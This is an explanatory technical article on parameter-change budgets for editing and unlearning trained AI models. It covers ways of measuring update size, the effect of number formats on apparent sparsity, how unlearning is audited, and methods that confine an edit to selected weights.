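# Parameter-change budgets: limiting, measuring and auditing small edits to trained AI models

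## What is a parameter-change budget?

A parameter-change budget is a limit, set in advance, on how much an edit may alter a trained AI model. A model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. After release, the people who run the model may need to correct an answer or make it forget something, and they can do so by changing some of the parameters directly. This can also damage abilities they didn't mean to change. A budget keeps the edit small in the hope that it will have small side effects and that an outsider will be able to check it.

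### Parameters, layers and checkpoints

A very small network could score emails for spam using three numbers: how many links the email contains, how many capital letters it contains, and how many earlier messages came from the same sender. These inputs feed two processing units, called neurons, in a middle layer, and both neurons feed a single output, the spam score. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Six connections lead into the middle layer and two lead out, so the network has eight weights. Engineers write the first six as a table with two rows and three columns, called a weight matrix, and the other two as a smaller matrix. "Parameter" is the more general term for a weight. Large language models have billions of parameters in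 many layers.

Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. In the first stage, pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a narrower collection, such as radiological images. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment. An edit changes the parameters of the checkpoint in use from θ₀ to θ, and the update is the difference, δ = θ − θ₀. For the spam network, δ is a list of eight numbers. If an edit only raises one weight from 0.4 to 0.7, δ contains one 0.3 and seven zeros.

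An edit aimed at a single answer can change others, because in most networks every prediction depends on all the parameters. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, measured this effect on an image classifier with an error rate of 6.3%. They made 1,000 separate edits, each using ordinary training steps to make the classifier assign a random label to one test image. On average, a single edit shifted the error rate on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points.

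### Why people change a deployed model

Correcting an error is the simplest case. In an example from *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), a runner breaks the marathon record, and a language model that still names the old holder needs to name the new one without changing its answers to other questions. A lookup table could override the model's answer to the known question, but Sinitsin and colleagues point out that this fails when someone words the question differently.

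Researchers use "unlearning" to mean deleting the influence of particular data, so that the model behaves as if training had never included them. This may be needed when a person withdraws permission to use her records, for instance under the European right to erasure. Suppressing a behaviour has the more modest aim of stopping certain outputs, such as instructions for making a toxin or predictions of one disease. In *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026) set out to stop a clinical classifier from predicting one disease, with "parameter-change constraints" in mind.

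Editing and unlearning have similar formal definitions. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines each as a rule with two cases. The new model must answer untargeted questions as the old one did. On targeted questions, editing requires a particular new answer, whereas unlearning requires only that the old answer not appear. If the new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know", unlearning becomes a kind of editing. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) similarly treats both as one optimisation over the parameters, with only the target output differing.

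Teaching a model to refuse does not amount to deleting data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing data's influence from suppressing outputs. A model that has learned to refuse may still hold the information in its parameters. A model may also produce a phone number it never saw, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods for language models by the same distinction. Some of the suppression methods it lists work only on the prompt or the output. These leave the parameters unchanged (δ = 0), so they satisfy any budget without removing any of the data's influence.

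### Why not train again from scratch?

Retraining on corrected data is the obvious way to fix an error or meet a deletion request, and the spam network could be retrained in a moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of a developer's computing bill goes on experiments that retraining would not repeat, so the cost of the final training runs is a better guide to the cost of retraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs for its released models. At the Chinese company MiniMax, the final runs took 22.6% of $141 million, or about $32 million. Even these smaller sums are too much to spend on correcting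 one wrong answer or deleting one person's records. A developer could save up deletion requests and retrain once for each batch, an option that Bogen and colleagues consider, but thousands of requests would still require many retrainings.

Retraining is expensive, and the training data may be spread across several institutions or no longer accessible. Changing a fact by retraining also requires finding every passage that states it in an enormous body of unsorted text. Even then, Zhu and colleagues note, the new model will be only about as reliable on the corrected fact as it is on facts in general.

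### The problem in two versions

Let L(θ) be an editing loss, a number that is low when the parameters θ give the wanted answers on the targeted cases. With a hard limit, the problem is to

minimise L(θ₀ + δ) over δ, subject to size(δ) ≤ B,

where size is whatever measure the editor has chosen and B is the budget. With a penalty, it is to

minimise L(θ₀ + δ) + λ · size(δ) over δ,

where λ is a positive number that sets the price of each unit of change.

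Zhu and colleagues used the hard limit. They wanted to cap the damage to facts outside the edit, but enforcing that cap took too much computation. They instead capped the distance between the new and old parameters, reasoning that the loss changes little close to θ₀. The budget is therefore a proxy for the damage. If the limit is very small, the model does not learn the new facts, and if it is very large, accuracy on all the other facts falls almost to zero.

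A hard limit guarantees only that the update is no larger than B. Anyone with both checkpoints can check this by subtracting one from the other. The limit does not guarantee that the edit works, that other behaviour stays the same, or that the search found the best edit within the limit.

The penalty gives a much looser bound on the size of the update. With no update, the total of loss and penalty is L(θ₀). If the search ends with a total no higher than that, and L cannot fall below zero, the size of the update is at most L(θ₀)/λ. With a starting loss of 4 and λ = 0.1, the bound is 40, which may be far above the edit's actual size. Some methods don't have even this bound. For example, gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, lowers the log-probability of the old text, which can fall without limit.

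For convex problems, which are bowl-shaped with no separate dips, the right λ gives the same solution as a given B, but deep networks are not convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a single-variable example in which no λ works. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, where cos x represents the editing loss and sin x the size of the edit. The solution is x = π/6, where the size is exactly 0.5 and the loss is about 0.87. If a penalty of λ sin x replaces the limit, the solution is the largest available edit when λ is below 1 and no edit when λ is above 1.

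Finding a suitable penalty can also take several training runs. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues repeat from earlier work, it took seven full runs to find one that trained a network with at least half of its parameters at zero. For an auditor, their more important point is that a stated limit improves accountability, because a given model either meets it or doesn't, and raising it is a visible change. Lowering λ also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

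They concede that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a model may meet a constraint on its training data but break it on new data. The problem with new data hardly affects a parameter-change budget. If the size of an update is measured using only the parameters, new data can't change whether the update is within the limit.

### Four things that go by the name of budget

Researchers use "budget" for limits on four things: how many parameters change, how far they move, which parts of the model may change, and how much computing power the edit uses. Three edits to the spam network show that an edit can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

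| Edit | Parameters changed | Distance moved | Layer affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One middle-layer weight rises by 5 | 1 | 5 | middle |
| All eight weights rise by 0.1 | 8 | 0.28 | both |
| Both output weights rise by 1 | 2 | 1.41 | output |

A limit of two changed parameters rules out only the edit that slightly changes all eight. A distance limit of 1 permits only that edit. A rule restricting changes to the output layer permits only the edit to the output weights.

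Published budgets can combine these quantities. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) divides a model's parameters into groups and lets an unlearning method change only selected groups, which together may contain at most B parameters. This limits both the location and the number of changes, but not how far each parameter moves. The count includes every parameter in the selected groups, whether or not it changes.

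*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses "edit budget" to mean the number of training steps allowed for an edit. Its budgets range from 30 to 150 steps, compared with 800 for the retrained model used as a reference. The number of steps is a poor guide to the size of the update, since thirty large steps can change a model's parameters more than a thousand tiny ones.

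### The model that deletion aims at

In unlearning, the forget set is the part of the training data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained reference is the model that the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) defines an unlearning algorithm as one that takes the trained model, the data and the forget set, and returns a model close to such a reference with less computation than retraining. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the reference is strictly a probability distribution over possible models.

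A budget measures how far a model has moved from the original, which doesn't establish deletion, because deletion requires the model to be close to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) distinguishes comparing the unlearned model with the original, which shows how much it changed, from comparing it with retrained models, which shows whether the change is consistent with retraining. A model can also change too much. Suppose a retrained model would still answer 60% of the questions about the forget set from general knowledge. An unlearned model that answers none of them has overshot by 60 percentage points, and it may stand out for that reason. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore scores a model by how far its results on forgetting and retained performance are from those of a retrained model, in either direction.

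Distance between parameters is a poor test of whether an edit has matched the result of retraining, because retraining does not lead to a single known point in parameter space. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) compares one original model with three retrained ones. One retrained model lay 141.757 from the original and 141.913 from another retrained model, so the retrained models were no nearer to each other than to the model they were meant to replace. A tight budget around the original would exclude them all. A small edit could still succeed, because very different parameters can produce much the same behaviour, so the test of success has to compare the models' behaviour.

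*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found, in experiments with a small open language model, that the outcome of unlearning depended on the path training took, but the size of δ does not reflect that path.

### Three claims in the word "auditable"

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) treats auditability as separate from how well a method forgets, how well it preserves other abilities and how much private information still leaks. Auditability covers three claims: that somebody can list the change, that they can check the procedure, and that they can demonstrate the result. Each claim needs its own test.

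The modest claim is that an auditor who has both checkpoints can list the change, by subtracting one from the other to see which parameters moved and by how much. A small budget makes the list shorter or the numbers in it smaller. But the auditor can't tell from a 0.3 rise in weight number three whether the forget set, the training data the model is meant to unlearn, still has any influence.

Checking the procedure means establishing that the editor ran the algorithm they claim to have run. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this is the only claim about unlearning that can be audited. A training step uses the average effect of a small batch of examples, and a different batch, without the data to be forgotten, can have nearly the same average effect. Training can therefore produce the same final parameters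 with or without that data. If unlearning were defined only by closeness to a retrained model, an editor could sometimes claim to have unlearned the data without changing the model.

Demonstrating the result means showing that the edited model behaves as the retrained reference would. That reference usually does not exist, because the model was edited to avoid retraining. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) concludes that definitions tied to a retrained model generally cannot be audited, and proposes a statistical criterion on the outputs instead.

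Sarmasarkar and colleagues test the result more directly. Their auditor trains and unlearns many times, with a different random selection of batches in the forget set each time, and then guesses from the finished model which batches were selected. Guesses that reliably beat chance are evidence of poor unlearning. Several widely used methods without a formal guarantee did badly, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set. Methods with a proven guarantee passed, meaning that the audit did not refute them. The experiments used an image collection and Shakespeare's text, where repeated training is feasible. An auditor could not run the same test at full scale on a model that takes too much compute to retrain even once.

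## How is the size of an update measured?

The edits to the spam network showed that a change can be small by one measure and large by another. Three possible updates to a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, which holds a million weights, help compare a wider range of measures. Update A changes one weight by 10. Update B adds 0.001 to every weight. Update C also moves every weight by 0.001, but up or down at random.

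### Measures of the separate changes

The simplest measure is the number of changed parameters, which researchers call L0:

‖δ‖₀ = the number of parameters i with δᵢ ≠ 0.

L0 is 1 for update A and a million for B and C. Dividing L0 by n, the total number of parameters, gives the fraction changed. L0 would still be 1 for update A if its one changed weight changed by 10,000, while adding a billionth to every weight would make the fraction changed 100%.

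L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs:

‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|.

The L1 norm is 10 for A and 1,000 for B and C. It doesn't show whether an edit is concentrated or spread out, because one change of 10 has the same L1 norm as ten thousand changes of 0.001.

L2 is the straight-line distance already used for the spam network:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

Squaring makes large changes count for more. Update A is now the largest, at 10, while B and C are both √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1. The L2 distance can be small even when every weight has changed. It also grows with the size of the model. Moving every weight by 0.001 gives a distance of 1 in this matrix and 100 in a model with ten billion parameters.

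L∞ is the largest single change:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The L∞ norm is 10 for A and 0.001 for B and C. A limit on L∞ caps how far each weight can move, but not how many weights can move.

Editors can also divide the distance by the size of the original weights:

relative size = ‖δ‖₂ / ‖θ₀‖₂.

If the original weights are typically about 0.02, their L2 norm is about 20, so A is a 50% change and B and C are 5% changes. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the training stages of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, changed the weights by 9.8% of their size. Each of the two later stages changed them by less than 0.5%. A single ratio for a whole model can be small even when one small layer has changed completely. It also can't distinguish useful changes from destructive ones.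 In another model, a random update as large as the real one cut accuracy on school mathematics from 59.5% to about 5%.

### Measures of the matrix as a whole

Shuffling the changes around the matrix would leave all these numbers the same, although it could alter what the layer computes. A layer multiplies its list of input numbers, x, by the weight matrix, so an update shifts the result by δx. The spectral norm is the largest such shift relative to the size of the input:

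spectral norm of δ = the maximum of ‖δx‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ over all non-zero inputs x.

Update B has its greatest effect on an input of 1,000 equal numbers. If they are all 1, every output shifts by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The shift is then as long as the input, so the spectral norm is 1. In update C, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel, whatever the input. Because update C is a large matrix with random signs, its spectral norm is close to 0.001 × (√1,000 + √1,000), or about 0.063.

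The spectral norm measures only the update's effect on the worst-case input, which may never occur in use. It also applies to one matrix at a time, so measuring a whole model's update requires a rule for combining the norms, such as taking the largest.

Rank is the number of independent directions in which an update changes a matrix. Update A has one non-zero row, and update B has 1,000 identical rows. Both have rank 1, because each equals a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Update C almost certainly has the full rank of 1,000, because random rows are very unlikely to be combinations of one another.

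| Measure | Update A | Update B | Update C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights (L0) | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| L1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| L2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| L∞ | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Spectral norm | 10 | 1 | about 0.063 |
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Update A is the smallest by L0 and L1 and the largest by L2, L∞ and spectral norm. B and C are identical in the first four rows, but B's spectral norm is about 16 times C's, and C's rank is 1,000 times B's.

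Rank says nothing about the size of an update, and it is very sensitive to noise. Every matrix has a list of singular values, which give its strength in each independent direction. The largest is the spectral norm, and the rank is the number that are not zero. Adding the faintest random noise to update B would raise its rank from 1 to 1,000. Researchers therefore count only singular values above some cutoff, or use a softer measure such as stable rank:

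stable rank = (L2 ÷ spectral norm)².

This is 1 for A and B and about 250 for C.

The choice of rank measure can greatly affect how a real update compares with random noise. Altaf fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model on instructions and made this comparison. Counting singular values at least 1% as large as the largest, the update had 97% of full rank and the noise had 99.6%. But the noise's stable rank was 4.5 times the update's. Both results are correct, because the update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

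### Bits needed to store the difference

Another measure is the length of the shortest file that turns the old checkpoint into the new one. If an edit changes k of n parameters and each new value takes b bits, a simple list of positions and values needs about

k × (log₂ n + b) bits.

Update A needs 20 bits for the position and 32 for the value, or 52 in all. The same kind of list would take 52 million bits for update B, but an instruction to add 0.001 to every parameter takes very few. Update C needs about a million bits, one for each sign. The number of bits depends on the encoding, and a short file can describe a very large change.

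Engineers use such files to send updated models between computers during training. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) recorded the positions and new values of the weights that had changed since the last transfer. For a model with seven billion parameters, the average file was 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full checkpoint. The receiving computer could rebuild the new checkpoint exactly.

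In a file that stores only the changed weights, their positions take up much of the space. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that about 0.6% of the weights changed between transfers. Storing only the new values would make the file about 160 times smaller than the full model. Adding a 32-bit position to each 16-bit value triples the file's size, making it about 54 times smaller than the full model. Before compression, the files in their experiments were 32 to 54 times smaller.

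### Measures that need data

All the measures so far use only the two sets of parameters. A Fisher-weighted distance also takes account of how sensitive the model's outputs are to each parameter:

Fisher-weighted distance = √(Σ Fᵢ δᵢ²), where Fᵢ is the average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)².

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to output y for input x, and the average is over sample inputs and the model's own outputs. Fᵢ is large if a slight change in parameter i would noticeably change those probabilities. The formula treats each parameter separately, so it misses cases where two changes reinforce or cancel each other. A full version includes every pair of parameters, but for a model with a billion parameters it would need a table of a billion billion numbers.

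The weighting also depends on the sample. Suppose an editor calculates it for the spam network using emails that contain no links. The weights on the link count then have F = 0, so the editor could change them by any amount without increasing the distance, even though the changes would damage the network's results on emails that do contain links.

KL divergence compares the models' outputs directly:

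KL = the average over inputs x of Σ p₀(y | x) log [p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)],

where p₀ is the original model, p is the edited one and the sum runs over the possible outputs y. If an edit lowers the probability of spam for one email from 90% to 80%, the divergence for that email is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037.

Swapping the two models gives a KL divergence of 0.044, so a report should state the direction in which it calculated KL. For very small updates, KL is about half the square of the full Fisher-weighted distance.

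KL can be zero even when many parameters have changed, and it measures only the sampled inputs. It is still the closest of these measures to what users notice. In the experiments in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), it predicted the loss of old abilities better than any measure of the weights did.

### Trained parameters and changed parameters

Developers often describe an edit by the number of parameters they trained, which can be far smaller than the number that changed. The usual reason is a low-rank adapter. This method, known as LoRA, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, P and Q, whose product is the update:

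new matrix = W + PQ.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-1 adapter consists of one column p and one row q. Together they contain 8,192 trained numbers, 0.05% as many as the matrix holds. The weight in row i and column j changes by pᵢ × qⱼ, so if none of the trained numbers is zero, all 16,777,216 weights change. Every row of the update is a multiple of q, so the weights can't change independently, but nothing limits the size of the changes.

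The count also depends on where the developer stores the adapter. If P and Q stay in a separate file, comparing the original matrix before and after the edit shows zero changed entries. If the developer merges the adapter into the matrix, the same comparison can show 16.8 million. The model behaves the same either way, apart from rounding.

An update can also change few weights and have full rank. Adding 1 to each diagonal weight of the same matrix changes only 4,096 weights, half as many numbers as the rank-1 adapter trains, but the update's rank is 4,096. A limit on rank and a limit on the number of changed weights are therefore separate restrictions.

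### Different weights, same function

Distances between parameters also depend on an arbitrary choice about how to write the network down. In many networks each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If someone multiplies all the weights into such a neuron by 10, its output becomes ten times larger. Dividing the weights out of the neuron by 10 then cancels the effect exactly. In symbols, for any positive c,

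(v/c) × ReLU(c u·x) = v × ReLU(u·x),

where u is the list of weights into the neuron and v is the weight out.

Suppose a neuron in the spam network has incoming weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 and an outgoing weight of 1. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives 6, 8, 0 and 0.1. The weights have moved an L2 distance of about 9, but the network gives every email the same score as before. The distance grows without limit as the scaling factor increases.

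The same rescaling can make a real edit look smaller. In the original network, raising the outgoing weight from 1 to 1.5 is an edit of size 0.5. In the rescaled network, the equivalent edit raises it from 0.1 to 0.15, an edit of size 0.05. A limit of 0.1 blocks the first edit and permits the second, even though the two networks behave identically before and after the edit. KL divergence is the same in both cases. So is the Fisher-weighted distance, because the output is ten times as sensitive to the outgoing weight when that weight is ten times smaller. To prevent this, a budget has to measure from the original checkpoint and count any rescaling as part of the edit.

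Language models allow similar rewrites. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewrote attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. They rotated the numbers produced by one weight matrix and changed the next matrix to undo the rotation, which left the layer's output exactly the same. When they trained the rewritten model, the positions that changed in the rotated matrices overlapped with those that changed in the original less than chance would produce. So even the location of an update can depend on how the network is written.

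### Does reinforcement learning change only a few parameters?

The reported size of an update can depend heavily on the details of measurement, as a dispute over reinforcement learning shows. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after this training. Reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the parameters across seven algorithms and ten models, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

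Nearly all the weight matrices had sparse updates, and the average rank of these updates was above 99% of the maximum. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training for two algorithms, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. The resulting models performed at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their weights matched the originals' weights. The researchers concluded that sparsity was intrinsic to this kind of training, mainly because the model learns from text close to what it would already write.

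Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity in their own experiments had a different cause, the number format used in training. Their updates were sparse when they trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. When they repeated the training in float32, a 32-bit format, the sparsity vanished and the models performed identically.

#### How rounding hides a change

Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gaps between the numbers it can store grow with their size. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the stored numbers are 1/8,192 apart, or about 0.000122. A weight of 0.02 falls in this range and is stored as the nearest of them, 164/8,192, or about 0.0200195. A training step has to change the stored weight by at least half a gap, about 0.000061, or it rounds back to its old value.

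Miahi and Belilovsky describe 0.000003 as a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, and one step usually moves a weight by no more than about that much. A step of this size is 20 times too small to change the stored weight. In float32, the gaps between representable values near 0.02 are about 0.000000002, so the same step changes the stored weight immediately.

If the software keeps a float32 master copy of the weights, small steps add up, and the bfloat16 version of the weight moves to its next value after 21 steps in the same direction. Without a master copy, each step starts again from the rounded weight, so even 10,000 such steps would leave it unchanged.

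#### The effect of the tolerance

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged, although bfloat16 can represent more than 100 values in between. The problem affects weights smaller than about 0.002, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart.

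In the original data, the choice of tolerance sometimes made a large difference. In a model called Eurus-7b-kto, 4% of the parameters counted as changed with a tolerance of 0.00001, and 28% with a tolerance of 0.00000001. For DeepSeek's mathematics model, the same switch raised the figure only from 31.5% to 31.9%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues dropped the fixed tolerance and counted a parameter as changed if its stored value differed at all. On a newer set of models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the parameters unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer parameters than supervised fine-tuning, but in several models it changed more than half of them.

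#### What later work found

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that rounding explains only part of the sparsity. Most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate, as expected if rounding was hiding small changes. But their training software kept its running totals in float32, so they think something else must also contribute. They also compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the weights that changed in both runs of a pair made up about 58% of those that changed in either, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Rounding could account for part of this overlap, since all five runs began with the same weights and small weights need the smallest steps to change.

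Studies from 2026 give rounding the larger role. Miahi and Belilovsky examined training steps in five models and found that about 99% of the parameters received a non-zero training signal at each step, but about 99% of the weights were unchanged after rounding to bfloat16. They argue that the number format sets the smallest change that can register, and that reinforcement learning updates fall below it because training becomes unstable at higher learning rates. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the share of bfloat16 weights that changed grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate before levelling off, which supports this account.

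Hu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, having measured one training run of a 30-billion-parameter model in four number formats. The figures are averages for the changes between consecutive transfers of the weights.

| Number format | Parameters changed |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The training was the same in every row, so the format alone explains why the share of parameters that show a change ranges from nearly all to fewer than one in a thousand. Quantisation to even fewer bits would usually hide more of the changes.

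Figures for one step and for a whole run are not comparable. A step may change 1% of the stored weights, but different steps change different weights, so the total grows over the run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which still uses the tolerance of 0.00001, found that the share of changed parameters grew as training went on. Mukherjee and colleagues had seen the same pattern, and in one run the share levelled off at around 20%.

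Supervised training can produce sparse updates too. In Altaf's first experiments, which stored the weights in bfloat16 without a master copy, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. When Altaf switched to float32, almost every weight changed. Rounding can also distort the rank of an update. In the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B, only 13% and 3% of the update's directions, respectively, were stronger than rounding error alone could produce. Altaf also notes that Mukherjee and colleagues did not state the cutoff they used when they found that updates were nearly full rank.

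Losing changes to rounding can hurt a model's performance. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, trained robot-control models on demonstrations. Without a master copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights at every check. Adding the copy raised one model's success rate on simulated tasks from 89.0% to 97.7%, and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a learning rate ten times lower. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such difference in their setting, so a sparse update may come from successful training or from training in which rounding erased most of the changes.

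The evidence favours Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation of why so many changes are exactly zero. The original finding still holds for the files developers release. If a developer publishes and runs a model in bfloat16, an auditor who compares the files from before and after training will find many identical weights. But the auditor can't conclude that training left those weights unchanged, or that the float32 copies would match.

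### What a reported figure has to state

A figure such as "5% of parameters changed" means little unless the reader knows the measure, the tolerance, the number format, and whether it counts the parameters that an edit was permitted to change or those that actually changed. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HypoLoop*, count permitted changes. Their methods correct scientific prediction models by editing a limited set of weights. In one test, placing the same number of editable weights in different parts of a fluid-flow model cut its error by 59% or 48% compared with a fixed choice of location, depending on which language model planned the edits. In a test on estimating depth from images, they kept the same 33 editable weights and changed only the rule for fitting them, which cut the error by 13%. In both tests, different edits had the same number of permitted changes.

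The report should also identify the exact starting checkpoint. Altaf found that OLMo 2 1B's supervised fine-tuning had started from a different checkpoint than the main published version of its base model. The two sets of weights had no measurable similarity, and the correct starting checkpoint was in a separate branch of the files. Yet the difference between the unrelated models had almost the same stable rank as the real update, so stable rank would not have revealed that the wrong checkpoint had been used.

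In data from Mukherjee and colleagues, preference training changed 18.6% of Tulu 3 8B's parameters by more than 0.00001 and 24.0% by more than 0.00000001. These figures compare the released bfloat16 checkpoints from before and after the training, which could change every parameter.

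## How can an update be confined to a few chosen parameters?

The sparse updates in reinforcement learning were largely a side effect of small steps and rounding. An editor can also make an update sparse on purpose by choosing in advance which parameters may change. Methods that do this score each parameter by how suitable it is for the edit, then train the model with all but the selected parameters frozen.

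### Gradient masks

Each training step uses the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. Ordinary training moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient mask is a second list of the same length, with a 1 for each selected parameter and a 0 for each frozen one. The editor multiplies the two lists entry by entry before taking the step:

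new θ = θ − η × (m ⊙ ∇L(θ)),

where η is the learning rate, m is the mask, ∇L(θ) is the gradient and ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. For the spam network, the mask (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) restricts an edit to the two output weights.

If the mask contains k ones, training can change at most k parameters, however long it lasts, but the mask doesn't limit how far those parameters move. The mask works only if nothing else changes the frozen parameters. Many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of its gradient, so the editor has to switch it off for the frozen weights.

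A mask can leave a large part of the model editable. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) ranks neurons and selects the highest-ranked until they contain 30% of all the parameters. It then resets the selected weights to random starting values and retrains them on the retain set, so each can end up far from its old value. Masks also work with low-rank adapters. *SPARE* (2026) multiplies the adapter's update by a mask, so the update changes only the selected weights.

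### Choosing the most relevant weights

A common score is the size of the gradient on the forget set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, select parameter i if

|∂L_forget / ∂θᵢ| ≥ γ,

where L_forget is the loss on the forget set and γ is a threshold. They usually set γ to the median, which leaves half of the model's parameters editable. They then train the selected weights to give random wrong labels to the images in the forget set, while continuing to train on the correct labels in the retain set.

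In one experiment, SalUn made an image classifier unlearn a random tenth of its training images. The classifier's results differed from a retrained model's by an average of 1.15 percentage points across four measures: accuracy on the forgotten images, on the remaining training images and on new images, and a test of whether an attacker could tell that the forgotten images had been in the training data. The average difference was 7.15 points for random labelling without a mask. SalUn took less than three minutes, and retraining took 43.

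A large gradient on the forget set doesn't show that a weight matters only to the forget set. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, therefore compare two Fisher values, which measure how sensitive the model is to a parameter. They select parameter i if

Fᵢ(forget set) > α × Fᵢ(all training data).

Instead of training the selected weights, they multiply each one by

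β = min(λ × Fᵢ(all training data) / Fᵢ(forget set), 1).

Suppose α is 10, λ is 1, and a weight of 0.5 has a Fisher value of 50 on the forget set and 2 on all the data. The ratio is 25, which is above α, so the weight shrinks to 0.5 × 2/50 = 0.02. A weight with a ratio of 5 stays unchanged. The developer needs to calculate the Fisher values for all the training data only once and can then discard the data.

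The threshold α sets how specialised a weight must be before the method shrinks it, so the number of changed weights depends on the model and the forget set. An editor who can change only a fixed number of weights would have to adjust α until the count fits. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a later version that divides each ratio by the largest ratio in its layer, which stops layers with naturally large gradients from dominating the selection.

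### Choosing the least sensitive weights

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, also use Fisher values, but they select the weights with the lowest ones. Their method, TaLoS, is meant for task arithmetic, in which an editor fine-tunes a model on one task and subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a reusable update δ. Adding δ to the original model improves its performance on the task, and subtracting δ makes it worse. Different teams may produce updates separately and then combine them, so each update needs to avoid affecting performance on the other tasks.

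For a small edit, the change in the model's output for an input x is approximately

Σ gᵢ(x) δᵢ,

where gᵢ(x) shows how fast the output rises as parameter i rises. This sum should be zero for every input that belongs to another task. An editor who has no data from the other tasks can't check that directly. But if the edit changes only weights whose gᵢ is close to zero on every task, the sum has to be small. With k editable weights that each move by at most μ and have gradients no larger than s, it is at most k × μ × s.

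This works only if the same weights are insensitive on every task. A weight can have a Fisher value of zero merely because the sample never uses it, as in the example of emails without links. To check this, Iurada and colleagues used data from one task to find the least sensitive 10% of weights, set them to zero, and tested the model on the other tasks. Its accuracy hardly changed, which they attribute to pre-training on a very broad mixture of data.

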